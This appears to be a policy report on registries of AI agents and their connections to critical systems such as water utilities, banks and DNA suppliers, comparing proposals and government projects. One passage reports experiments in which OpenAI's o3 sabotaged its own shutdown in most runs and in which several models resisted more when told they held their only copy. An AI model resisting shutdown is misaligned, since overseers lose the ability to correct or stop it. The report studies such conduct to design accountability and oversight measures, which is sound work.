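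The official rounds have been stricter. For the 2026 round in Malta, Mamo TCV Advocates' *Reminder* (2026) told companies that their registers would comply only once the regulator's website marked them "Accepted". The European authorities do not appear to have published a comparable pass rate for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much the data have improved. *DORA registers of information*, a paper from the banking trade association AFME, says the association's members consistently named the register among the most difficult parts of DORA because it required so many fields and such a wide range of information.

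Reports on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, offer better evidence that quality can improve. Both parties to a derivative in the EU generally report it. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From ESMA’s 2025 Report On Quality And Use Of Data* says about 30 per cent of reports had no matching report from the other party in mid-2024. By early 2026 this had fallen to between 10 and 12 per cent, an improvement ESMA credits to a standard file format and a standard code for each product. However, about 10 per cent of reports still lacked a valuation, roughly the same as in mid-2024.

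These results are the best reply to the objection that companies would fill a tool access registry with errors. Many errors are blanks and mismatched formats, which software can find, and standard codes can prevent others. But a register could pass all 116 checks and still omit the bank's most dangerous supplier. A supervisor would need another record, such as the supplier's list of customers, to find that omission.

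### Whether both sides should report

To reduce the cost of duplicate reporting, the European regulator ESMA has proposed that companies "report once" instead of sending overlapping information under three sets of trading rules. It found that companies would recover the cost of the change in three to four years and then save 22 to 24 per cent a year, while national regulators would save 9 to 11 per cent of their running costs. *Report once* (Wilkes, 2026) reports criticism that the returns would be small and that the plan would not fit with single-sided reporting, in which only one party reports each trade. In the United States, the SEC has asked whether it should narrow CAT's two-sided reporting.

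For AI agents, the deployer's separate report is worth keeping but could be short. It would need only the agent's identifier, the model version, the interface and whether the agent can change anything through it. Having the deployer just confirm the utility's entry would save more time, but it would miss any connection the utility had forgotten.

### Finding the suppliers everyone uses

DORA's register also helps the European authorities decide which technology suppliers are critical to the financial system. They can count how many companies rely on each supplier and see what they use it for. The 2024 trial covered more than 25,000 contracts and about 10,000 suppliers, according to EY, even though most registers were incomplete.

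Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports 3,383 major technology incidents at EU financial companies in 2025, about 29 per cent of which began with an outside supplier. Two-thirds of all reported incidents caused little or no disruption. Because the figures come from the first year of official reporting, they cannot show whether the register has made failures less common.

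Some shared dependencies fall outside the register. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 led to many incident reports, but DORA's register lists technology contracts, not electricity supplies. Other dependencies are hidden several contracts down the supply chain. A bank might use three software companies to spread its risk without knowing that all three rent computers from Stratus. The German regulator has said it will demand more information about these supply chains.

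Agents would have long supply chains too. A list of Alder Valley's direct suppliers would include Harrow but miss Tarn and the developer of its model. The 180 utilities in the earlier example, whose agents all run on one model, might have no direct supplier in common. Even the shortest record therefore needs a model field.

Identifying a critical supplier does not give a regulator control over it. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that the European list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A water regulator might likewise find that most of its utilities depend on one foreign developer that the regulator has no power to inspect. It could still act through the utilities, for example by requiring them to keep enough trained staff to run the pumps without the developer's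 model.

Contractors and developers may object that these records would expose their customers, prices and methods. Trading firms face a greater risk from CAT, since a rival who obtained their orders might work out their strategies. The SEC's November proposal would allow only authorised regulatory staff to use the data, and only for regulatory purposes. A tool access registry could adopt the same restriction and leave out prices and instructions, which it does not need. The regulator could still publish how many utilities use each model without naming the utilities.

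## Proposals to identify and register AI agents

Since 2025, lawyers and AI researchers have published several plans to give agents an identity that outsiders can check. The European labels for trading algorithms do something similar within one firm, but the proposed identities would work across companies and be traceable to a person or business that a court could hold responsible. A tool access registry could borrow the plans' methods, but because the plans start from the agent instead of the dangerous system, most leave out records the registry would need.

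### The workshop proposal

In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, held a two-day workshop for 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published the resulting plan later that month. They want people harmed by an agent to be able to find whoever is responsible, even if an attacker has hidden the evidence.

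Under the plan, an agent registers with a third party, which links the agent to a principal and issues it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's number plate, the identifier means little to a passer-by, but the registry can trace it to a legal person. In digital identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each organisation sees a different identifier for the same user, so two organisations cannot match their records.

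The agent also has a profile at the registry, with four parts:

- a bill of materials, which lists the models inside the agent, the tests they have undergone and the company that provides the agent
- the principal
- the authorisation, meaning what the agent may do and who approved it
- extra fields for the industry or task, such as a short statement of the agent's purpose

A company that deals with the agent can choose to ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask the registry for particular parts of the profile. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow and release some or all of it through due process of law if the agent causes harm.

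Hadfield and colleagues say the plan needs no new law or public body, because existing and proposed technical standards support most of it. But they suggest that agents could be required to supply more information before riskier activities, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

### An agent orders DNA

Suppose Pellmoor Biologics, an invented company, uses an agent to buy synthetic DNA from Ashby Genes. Pellmoor's profile might look like this:

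| Part of the profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Example Model, version 4.2; biosecurity test of June 2026; agent supplied by Quill Lab Software |
| Principal | Pellmoor Biologics |
| Authorisation | Order DNA for enzyme research, up to $2,000 an order; approved by the head of research |
| Extra field | Purpose: improve an enzyme for washing powder |

The agent's first order is for part of a common enzyme gene. Ashby screens the sequence, finds nothing dangerous and checks only that the identifier is valid. A week later the agent orders a sequence that partly matches a toxin. Ashby requests the principal and the authorisation from the registry, sees that Pellmoor approved only enzyme research, and phones the head of research before making anything. If Pellmoor had not allowed Ashby to see those fields, Ashby could refuse the order. If somebody later misused DNA from an earlier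 order, investigators could ask a court to open the escrowed records.

The profile adds evidence of what the customer told its agent to do, which neither sequence screening nor customer screening provides. But an agent without an identifier could fill in Ashby's ordinary web form and pass for a human customer. The scheme would protect Ashby only if Ashby asked every customer whether an agent had placed the order and could detect a false answer.

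Pairwise identifiers could also make split orders harder to notice. If the agent divided a dangerous sequence among five DNA companies, each would see a different identifier, so they could not detect the split by comparing identifiers. The registry could link the orders, but only if all five companies queried it, and the workshop's plan does not include checking for such patterns.

The DNA example is favourable because an order takes time to make and ship. A pump command takes effect at once, so Alder Valley Water would have to query the profile before issuing a credential. As with the customer codes in the American trading database, hiding the responsible party would not suit a utility. The interface owner should see the principal from the start, and escrow should cover only details the owner does not need.

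The profile has no standard field for the systems an agent can operate. The authorisation might mention Ashby, or an industry might add a field for connections, but a regulator could not count on either. The regulator could look up Pellmoor's agent to learn what it is allowed to do, but could not get a list of every agent able to order from Ashby.

### What the other plans would record

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes parts that could make up such a system. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links it to an agent. A certificate makes a claim about the agent that others can verify, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. An agent ID contains a unique identifier and can link to both. A certificate that lists tools is close to a connection record, but it is much more useful if it names specific equipment, such as "can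 control pumps 1 to 4 at Eastfield" rather than "can control pumps". Chan and colleagues leave open whether anyone should keep a registry of the IDs.

They also suggest agent channels, which give agents a separate route into a service. If a malicious message began to spread between agents, the service could close that route and leave people's access open. A utility with an agent channel could do the same, and its count of agent credentials would be more reliable, provided that agents did not enter through the human route.

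Hadfield, a senior author of that paper, goes further in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). She wants the law to create a public identification system and require agents to register. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration. Cancelling a registration would work as an off-switch, because an unregistered agent could find few partners. This is stricter than the August plan, but the two are compatible if industry standards come first and the legal duty follows.

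Cancelling an agent's registration could disrupt a utility that depends on it. If 180 water utilities ran agents on one model and a regulator cancelled all their registrations at once, the utilities would immediately need another way to control their pumps. A registry for critical systems would therefore have to let regulators restrict an agent to read-only access or set a deadline, as well as cancel its registration outright.

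*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and the law would recognise an act as the company's only if it carried a valid signature. The manager could also issue tokens with narrower powers. For example, one copy of an agent might be able to inspect a home network's settings, while another could spend up to $100.

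A national registry would record each A-corp's owners and public keys, so a bank could use the keys to verify the A-corp's signature in milliseconds. The registry could also record limits on each key, such as asset type, maximum sum, market and expiry date. A transaction outside those limits would fail.

This plan is the closest to a connection record. If the registry replaced "market" with "interface", an entry could show that a key may set pumps 1 to 4 at Eastfield until 30 April. However, the A-corp would supply the entry, and the utility would not have to report keys it accepts that are missing from the registry. Arbel and colleagues also want anyone dealing with an A-corp to be able to verify its permissions. For pump controls, this would give attackers the list that the measures in earlier sections are meant to protect.

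*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration and relies on incentives to encourage registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records a defined set of attributes and brings legal protections. For full registration, the agent's backers must post a surety bond, which guarantees money for anyone the agent harms, and adopt a contract for settling disputes. Werbach expects the records to help insurers price the risk, which would draw more agents into the system.

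| Plan | Is registration compulsory? | Main contents | Are connections to particular systems recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | No, at least at first | Principal, models, tests, authorisation | No standard field |
| Chan and colleagues | Left open | Agent ID, linked legal identity, certificates | Perhaps, if a certificate lists tools |
| Hadfield | Yes, and counterparties must check | Agent's identity and who is accountable | Not specified |
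| Arbel and colleagues | Yes, eventually | Owners, public keys, limits on each key | Not by system, but the limits could be adapted |
| Werbach | No, but it brings legal benefits | Identifier, attributes, and a bond at the top level | Not specified |

### Why agents are hard to count

*How to Count AIs* opens with an imaginary case set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI visits because his network has been using a defence contractor's access point without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the change.

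It is unclear what counts as one agent. Copies of an agent may share a goal or compete with each other, while agents built on different companies' models may work together closely enough to behave as one. A long-running agent may receive a new model, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original is left, and a short-lived one may stop running before anyone asks about it. Researchers cannot yet settle these questions by looking inside the models, so they have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, which may mislead them. Hadfield and colleagues want an identity system to handle agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years.

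Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity connects an agent's action to a human, while thick identity picks out the agent itself, meaning whatever collection of software pursues one coherent set of goals. They think the law will need thick identity because owners cannot watch every decision their agents make, just as a shop cannot prevent every crime by its staff. They compare agents to twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what either does, so the other has no reason to behave.

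The proposal relies on financial incentives to influence which agents receive powerful keys. An agent needs computing power to do anything, and the A-corp pays for it, so a court fine makes the A-corp's goals harder to achieve. This gives the AI manager a reason to give powerful keys only to agents that share its goals. A-corps that choose badly should run out of money and disappear.

Nobody has tested this with a real A-corp. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model. Several models resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models treat the survival of a copy as relevant, but a response to the wording of a prompt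 is weak evidence that agents would manage a company's money prudently. Relying on bankruptcy to weed out bad agents is also a poor safeguard at a waterworks, where the first failure could poison people.

A tool access registry can perform most of its functions with minimal information about an agent's identity. Alder Valley can cancel a credential without knowing the agent's goals. To find other agents with the same fault, the registry operator needs the model and version, which it can record without defining what counts as one agent.

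### Instance, deployment or responsible party

Whoever runs a registry has to decide what gets an entry. Chan and colleagues favour identifying instances, much as an operating system gives each running program a number. An instance is one running copy of a model for a particular user, with its own tools, memory and history. Two instances of the same model may have different users and behave differently, so an investigator would want to tell them apart.

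Suppose Harrow Pump Services provides its pump agent to 20 utilities, and at each site the agent starts 17 temporary helpers every hour. That makes 408 helpers a day at one site and almost 3 million a year across all 20.

| One entry for each | Entries in the first year | What the entry tells an investigator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | About 3 million | Exactly which copy acted | Most entries describe software that no longer exists |
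| Deployment | 20 | Which agent, model and permissions were involved | Helpers share an entry |
| Responsible party | 1 | Whom to call | Nothing about what the agents can operate |

The deployment is the best unit to register. It lasts long enough for people to check it, it matches the way a utility grants access, and its entry can name the responsible party. The helpers belong in the activity log. If each helper's token carries the deployment's identifier, as it could under the A-corp design, an investigator can trace a helper's command back to the pump agent and then to Harrow.

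A helper given broader permissions than its parent would break this arrangement, so the control system should refuse any token that exceeds the deployment's recorded permissions. Merged agents need a separate rule, because if the pump agent and another contractor's leak detector began to share memory and act together, neither record would be accurate. The utility could treat the combination as a new deployment and suspend both credentials until the two contractors agreed who was responsible for it. Its contracts should require contractors to report mergers so that it can act on them.

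### Could ordinary software controls do the job?

Legal scholars often apply ideas developed for people to AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses the law of agency and the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which concerns the difficulty of getting someone to act in another person's interest. Desai and Riedl (2026) object to imposing human rules on software when computer science may have better remedies. They point to client-server design, in which a program sends requests and a separate computer decides whether to grant them. They argue that this handles some of the problems more effectively than the law could with a human agent.

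A server that limits a pump to 70 per cent rejects an agent's command to run it at 90 per cent, whatever led the agent to send it, whereas an employee forbidden to run the pump that high can do it anyway and be dismissed afterwards. A utility with a small budget should fund these limits before registration.

Limits on the server leave other problems unsolved. Checking an agent's credential does not show the utility whether Harrow has agreed to answer for the agent. Nor do the limits alert 19 other utilities that the same model has begun to misread sensors. A command within the limits, such as disconnecting a power line, can still be harmful at the wrong moment. The registry's supporters accept software controls, and Arbel and colleagues build the A-corp from the kinds of keys and tokens that businesses already use. The disagreement is about whether those controls are enough without a public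 record of who is responsible for each agent.

### Keeping a human responsible

Shruti Rajagopalan makes the strongest challenge to A-corps in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She points out that courts have long recognised nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but that human officeholders have always acted for them. Those people can be questioned, prosecuted or replaced. Giving an agent legal status would let people name it in a lawsuit, but would not necessarily supply a representative, any assets or a way to stop the agent.

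Rajagopalan tests five legal routes to compensation in three situations: one firm builds and deploys the agent, two known firms share those roles, or neither the builder nor the deployer can be identified. All five routes fail in the third situation because there is no one to hold responsible. She therefore opposes personhood for agents and proposes a system that draws on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and lorries. It combines registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, a traceable history and the power to suspend.

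Arbel and colleagues offer a partial answer, because their proposal requires every A-corp to have identifiable human owners and allows it to own assets. But they favour limited liability, under which the owners normally lose no more than they invested. Suppose Harrow put its pump agent into an A-corp worth $10,000 and the agent caused a $5 million flood. Alder Valley could ask a court to make Harrow pay by arguing that the A-corp had too little money. Arbel and colleagues want courts to accept such arguments readily, but Alder Valley would still bear the cost while it argued the case. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that companies might use personhood to shift liability onto agents.

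For high-consequence interfaces, Rajagopalan's approach is safer. The connection record should name a principal that accepts full responsibility, and the interface owner could require insurance or a bond like Werbach's before granting access. An A-corp might be useful for lower-stakes agents, such as one that buys office supplies.

### How much private companies can supply

Businesses could start a voluntary system without waiting for a legislature, and they could change the design if it failed. Chan and colleagues note that many online services already require a login, which connects an agent's actions to an account. Ride-hailing companies verify drivers because passengers want them to, and customers may want the same assurance about agents.

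But a login works with only one service, so it cannot connect an agent's behaviour at a bank to its behaviour at a DNA company, or link a helper to the agent that created it. Private certification also has a poor precedent. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies but often performed no checks. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a certificate, and one study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

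Hadfield replies that a private scheme binds only its members, so an outsider harmed by an agent has no contract to rely on. Arbel and colleagues add that an agent may lie about its identity, and that some businesses prefer not to know who they are dealing with because verification costs money and may lose them a customer. The people who drink Alder Valley's water never chose Harrow's agent and cannot refuse to deal with it. That is a good reason to make registration compulsory for agents at a waterworks, even if it is a weak reason to require it for shopping agents.

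Registration would also be easier to require for high-consequence systems. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their mandate that covers only risky fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. A tool access registry could go further and put the main duty on interface owners, whom regulators already know, instead of trying to find every agent. It would still be necessary to search for agents inside each company. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use them without approval, often without the directors' knowledge.

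### Agents that nobody controls

Registration seems least suited to the agents that cause the most alarm, those whose actions nobody can trace to an accountable person or institution. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson ask whether such agents would behave better if they had money to lose. They accept that this would work only if an agent has a lasting identity, values money and faces a legal system that can take it away.

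Nobody can order an untethered agent to register, so a registration rule has to apply to the businesses the agent depends on. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* compares such an agent to a stateless ship. No one forces the ship to adopt a flag, but ports can turn it away. Computing companies and payment firms could similarly refuse to serve an unregistered agent.

Broughel also acknowledges the main objection, that an agent could evade the rule by using private hardware, stolen credentials and cryptocurrency, so the rule would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that strict limits on agents' access to banks could drive them towards cryptocurrencies. Broughel answers that banks face the same problem with false identities and shell companies, and governments keep the identity checks because they improve behaviour at the margin.

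The rule is better suited to high-consequence interfaces than to the economy as a whole. If one seller of computing power refuses an untethered agent, the agent can find another, but only Alder Valley can grant access to its own pumps. An agent refused by the utility could get in only by stealing a credential or breaking in, and registration would not stop either.

### Who could shut an agent out

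A platform that can refuse agents can also exclude competitors. Agents that shop or search for a user mostly ignore the advertisements that fund many websites, so a large platform has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents away. If the platform also sold an agent and ran the registry, it could approve its own agent in a day and delay a rival's for months. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent identities could build on existing single sign-on services such as Google's. That would be convenient, but it would put a company that makes agents in charge of the identity system.

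Government control has risks too. Broughel recalls Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department initiative that ran from 2013 to 2017 and pressured banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers, including payday lenders and gun dealers. He argues that the government can legitimately use intermediaries when an open law targets conduct that nobody defends, but not when an examiner applies pressure in private. Heavy penalties could produce a similar result by accident. A utility facing a large fine for admitting one badly registered agent might accept only agents from the two or three biggest developers.

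Keeping registration separate from approval would reduce these risks. The registry operator would confirm the facts in an entry but would have no power to judge whether the agent was good enough. It should not sell agents or belong to a company that does. It should decide each application by a deadline, give reasons for any refusal and allow an appeal to someone outside the organisation. Following these steps before an emergency suspension would delay it, so the operator could suspend the agent first, with an appeal heard within days.

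In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would pair registration with a right of access to large platforms. This is a sensible exchange for an online shop, because a company that registers gets some protection against a platform that might favour its own agent.

The same right would be dangerous at a waterworks or a DNA company, because registration shows who answers for an agent but is little evidence that the agent can dose chlorine safely. Alder Valley must be free to refuse any agent, even a registered one, and to prefer a human operator. A developer that suspected unfair treatment could still complain to the water regulator, which could compare the utility's reasons for refusing the agent with the agents it had admitted.

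## Registries that governments and companies are building

Governments and companies have begun building registries of AI agents, although lawyers have not agreed on what counts as one agent. Most official schemes cover only agents that a government's own staff use, and most were unfinished in November 2026. Singapore has the broadest plans, with three projects under way and a fourth that its parliament has debated.

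| Project | Who runs it | What it would record or check | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of government agents | GovTech, the government's technology agency | Agents, their activities and the officers responsible | In development |
| Identity through domain names | IMDA, the media and communications regulator, with four companies | Whether an agent is genuine and who controls it | Demonstrated in October |
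| "Know your agent" protocol | MAS, the central bank | Identity, principal, authority, mandate, origins and reliability | Announced |
| National registry | Nobody yet | Identity and authorised actions | An MP's proposal |

### Singapore's registry of government agents

Singapore's GovTech is building its registry to cover the agents of 150,000 public officers, each of whom could run several. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reports that the registry will track each agent's owner and activities. The registry is part of AI Assistant Desk, a software suite through which GovTech wants to give every government employee a secure digital assistant.

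In June some officers were testing the suite, and GovTech planned a wider release later that year. On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told parliament that GovTech was still developing the registry. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), the registry is meant to help agencies track the agents they deploy and the officers responsible for them.

The need for a list grows as more people can build agents. GovTech increasingly expects public servants without engineering backgrounds to design their own automations, so a new agent could come from any department without the engineers who run the government's systems hearing about it.

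AI Assistant Desk would also restrict what agents can do. GovTech's examples include stopping an agent from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, and capping the number of recipients. The restrictions stay in place when GovTech replaces the underlying AI product, so a new model that behaves differently would still be unable to delete files. This partly addresses the problem of silent model updates.

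Public descriptions of the registry mention owners and activities, but not a list of the systems each agent can operate. GovTech is also developing an AI tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses. The tool is intended for about 2,000 government systems that hold citizens' data and transactions. If GovTech registered it as one agent with one owner, the entry would identify its owner but not show how many systems it could operate. A tool access registry would need a record for each of those systems that meets the definition of high-consequence.

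A second GovTech platform could supply that information. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* describes GovHarness, shared infrastructure on which agencies will build and run their agents. It handles the agents' connections to tools and lets developers observe what the agents do. Because GovHarness can record each connection as it sets it up, GovTech could fill in much of a connection record automatically. People would still have to enter the business reason for the access and the approving officer's name. The platform could not detect an agent that an officer ran on a commercial website with a government password.

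### The proposal for a national registry

The GovTech registry would be internal to the government. Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed on 4 November that Singapore consider an open registry in which any organisation could check an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* compares the idea to Singpass, the digital identity people in Singapore use for online services. Tin wanted open standards so that the registry could connect with other countries' systems and no company could confine agents to its own "walled garden".

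She also spoke of "biometric passporting" for agents. An agent has no face or fingerprint, so a registry would have to rely on something like a secret cryptographic key. This weakens the comparison with Singpass, because anyone who copies the key can pass the check as easily as the real agent.

Lau supported the proposal's aims but did not promise a registry. The government will first find out what works in industry, then provide common standards or infrastructure where companies leave gaps. It will use the results to decide whether Singapore needs a national registry.

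Governments have good reasons to wait, since the technical standards are unsettled and a government that chose one now might have to replace it. But companies are mostly building for shops and payments. Lau's examples were Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants distinguish legitimate agents from malicious bots, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which aims to secure payments that agents make for users. Merchants will pay for such checks because they want the sales. A waterworks sells nothing to the agents that connect to its pumps, so the market for checking those agents is small, and a government would probably have to fill this gap, among others.

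### Identifying an agent by its domain name

IMDA is exploring whether the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, could identify agents across platforms. It is working with Google, the domain name seller GoDaddy, and the security companies Infoblox and Cloudflare. In October 2026 the four companies demonstrated a design called Chain of Trust, which verifies an agent's identity during a transaction between independent platforms.

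Infoblox (2026) and GoDaddy support two draft standards that divide the work. DNS-AID lets an organisation publish information about its agents in DNS, so that other software can find and connect to them. The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives an agent a name and a way to prove that the name is its own. Suppose Tarn Automation, the company that runs the pump agent at Alder Valley Water, used both. The process might work like this:

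1. Tarn gives the agent a name under a domain that Tarn already owns.
2. A certificate authority, a company that vouches for identities online, issues a certificate linking the name to a public key. The agent's software keeps the matching private key secret.
3. Tarn publishes a DNS record with the agent's address and details of the certificate, and signs the record so that others can detect tampering.
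4. When the agent contacts the utility, it signs a message with its private key. The utility's software looks up the record and confirms that the signature, certificate and name all match.

The utility then has good evidence that whoever controls Tarn's domain also vouches for this agent. It would still need the connection record to find out which model the agent uses, what the agent may do to the pumps, and whether Harrow Pump Services, the maintenance contractor, has accepted responsibility.

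This design has the advantage that nobody has to run a new central list. Infoblox and GoDaddy argue that no single company or small group should control how people name, find or verify agents. Infoblox points out that DNS replaced the early internet's central directory with a system that anyone could join. The design would reduce the danger of a large platform controlling the identity system and favouring its own agents. However, both companies are in the domain name business and would gain if every agent needed a domain.

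DNS would be a poor way to shut down a dangerous agent, because computers cache earlier answers, meaning they store copies and reuse them until a time limit expires. Caches answer more than 90 per cent of roughly 500 trillion DNS queries a day, according to slides from a workshop held by the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2026). If Tarn deleted its agent's record at noon and the limit was one hour, some computers could go on accepting the old record until one o'clock. An hour's delay rarely matters for a website, but an agent could send hundreds of pump commands in that time. Alder Valley should therefore use DNS to check an agent before issuing a credential, and cut the agent off by cancelling that credential on Alder Valley's own control system.

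The same slides present DNS as more secure because an attacker with a stolen certificate or access token can still reach an application, whereas a tampered DNS record fails its signature check before the application receives anything. The check stops an attacker who alters the record on its way to the utility, but not one who takes over Tarn's account with its domain company, because he could then publish a false record with a valid signature.

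The slides also list about ten competing efforts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Some proposals elsewhere do not use DNS. Until one of these becomes the standard, a tool access registry should accept identifiers from several schemes and record which scheme each came from.

### A directory of agents and a directory of tools

GoDaddy already sells a service based on one of these drafts, called the ANS Registry. BetaNews' *GoDaddy introduces trusted identity naming system for AI agents* (2025) covered the announcement in October 2025, weeks before a preview for developers was due.

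Developers choose whether to register their agents. The registry ties each agent to a domain name, and anyone can confirm who owns the domain. For agents with "extended verification", the registry also confirms the organisation's identity. A permanent log shows when the registration began, when the developer renewed it and whether anyone revoked it. Registered agents receive a badge, which GoDaddy says helps users tell vetted agents from potentially malicious ones.

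The badge implies more than the basic check can establish. A criminal can buy a domain for a few dollars, perhaps one that differs from Tarn's by a single letter, and would pass the check because he owns it. Extended verification would make this harder, because he would also need a convincing organisation. Neither check tests how the agent behaves. An investigator could use the log to find out whether an agent had a valid registration on the night a pump failed, but not whether the agent could control the pump.

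The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a public registry of tools. The publisher of a tool server fills in a short file with the server's name, version and location. The registry's software checks that the publisher controls the online account or domain in the name. The registry stores this file but not the tool's code, and it leaves out private servers.

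A server for Alder Valley's pumps would be private, so the public registry would not list it. Even for a public server, the registry does not show which agents use it. Combining GoDaddy's directory with the registry of tools would produce long lists of agents and tools, but no record of which agent connects to which tool.

### Checking agents at Singapore's banks

The Singapore project closest to a tool access registry comes from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, and concerns payments. Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, told a conference on 19 November that some customers now give agents the login details of their financial accounts. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* quotes him advising against this because there is too little assurance that the agents are safe. His remark suggests that agents are already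 using borrowed logins at banks, a practice that could also undermine the access lists at power grids.

Customers have few alternatives to letting an agent use their login, because many financial institutions have not yet set terms for agents or built a separate way for them to connect. When an agent logs in as the customer, the bank cannot tell whether the customer has authorised the agent, or whether a payment is within its instructions. If the payment is wrong, it is unclear who should bear the loss.

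MAS plans to develop a "know your agent" protocol for exchanging this information. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that a bank would learn from it who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from, and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide what the agent may do and open a dedicated channel for it. Chia wants stronger checks for agents that have more discretion or can do more damage.

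The protocol grew out of an MAS initiative called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. The initiative is designed to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and to keep auditable records. MAS will also set up a sandbox, a controlled trial, in which agents handle digital money. In one of the two planned uses, an agent would monitor a company's cash and upcoming bills, then decide when to move funds. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set the terms for accepting each instruction.

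Suppose Harrow allowed an agent to pay its suppliers up to $20,000 at a time, and the agent tried to send $15,000 to a supplier Harrow had never used. The payment is within Harrow's limit, but the bank could have its own rule that a person must confirm any new recipient. The bank's record of the agent should contain both restrictions, because an auditor who saw only Harrow's would think the agent had more freedom than it did.

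This arrangement gives the main decision to the interface owner, as a tool access registry would. But the information would pass between a customer's agent and a bank, and MAS has not announced a shared list of the resulting connections. If the information about an agent's origins included a standard code for its model, each bank could at least search its own records for a faulty model.

### Unlisted agents in the Marine Corps

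The US Marine Corps wants a registry because it has lost track of the agents its members are making. Christopher Clark, who leads its AI work, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI* that Marines who could not previously write software now build tools that read their email. "Shadow AI" means AI that staff use without their organisation's approval. Clark says an agent built this way can access everything its builder can.

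Participants in a Marine Corps hackathon were to help create the registry. The Corps would use it to monitor and audit agents, and to see who has each one and who is using it. Clark hoped the Corps could start using the registry by the end of the year, but said much work remained, especially on identity. He also expected it to reduce the number of agents. A commander who finds 30 agents that all summarise email could keep the safest and retire the other 29, leaving fewer routes into the Corps' accounts.

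The agents that most worry Clark are also the hardest to list because they may work through a Marine's own account, like the agent using the grid engineer's login. Mallory Sword Glenn of Okta, which sells identity software, says agents often lack valid, unique identities. When one agent starts another, she says, investigators need to see which agent took each step and which human was behind it. Okta would profit from solving this problem, but her description matches Clark's.

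An organisation could look for unlisted agents by checking its network for traffic to AI companies and its invoices for AI subscriptions. Both methods would miss an agent that uses a free model running on somebody's laptop. An amnesty might uncover more agents, because a Marine who could register an unapproved agent and keep using it on a restricted account would have a reason to report it instead of hiding it to avoid punishment.

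Clark gave no figure for the number of unlisted agents, and the numbers that companies quote in this field should be read with care. GoDaddy, for example, promotes its registry with a projection that businesses will build more than a billion agents within three years. GoDaddy sells registration, and its forecast does not indicate how many existing agents employers have failed to notice.

### The control tower in the United Arab Emirates

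The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its federal services and operations to AI within two years. Its first AI agents already do government work ranging from tax auditing to customer support. McMullen writes in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower", which logs its actions and reasoning so that people and other AI systems can audit them continuously. McMullen, who runs a company that sells security software for agents, does not say how many agents have connected so far.

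The control tower is mainly an activity log, and it would hold far more than a registry of connections. But requiring every agent to connect would also produce a list of agents. Officials would not have to ask each department to fill in a form, and the list would stay current as agents started and stopped.

The list would be complete only if agents had to connect to the tower to work. A government could enforce this by, for instance, making its tax database refuse commands from any agent the tower does not recognise. If the rule were only a written policy, a department in a hurry could give an agent an ordinary account without connecting it to the tower. The agent would then be missing from both the log and the list, and auditors would see nothing wrong.

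McMullen supports the control tower but wants more than monitoring. She proposes giving every agent an identity tied to an accountable person or institution, and a mandate that specifies its task, limits and end date. Officials should be able to withdraw the mandate in one place and have every system refuse the agent at once. She also wants a signed record of each step that an auditor can verify without relying on the agent or its supplier. Independent verification matters for the tower's logs of reasoning because the agent writes the explanations in them. An auditor should give more weight to a tax database's own record of what changed than to these explanations.

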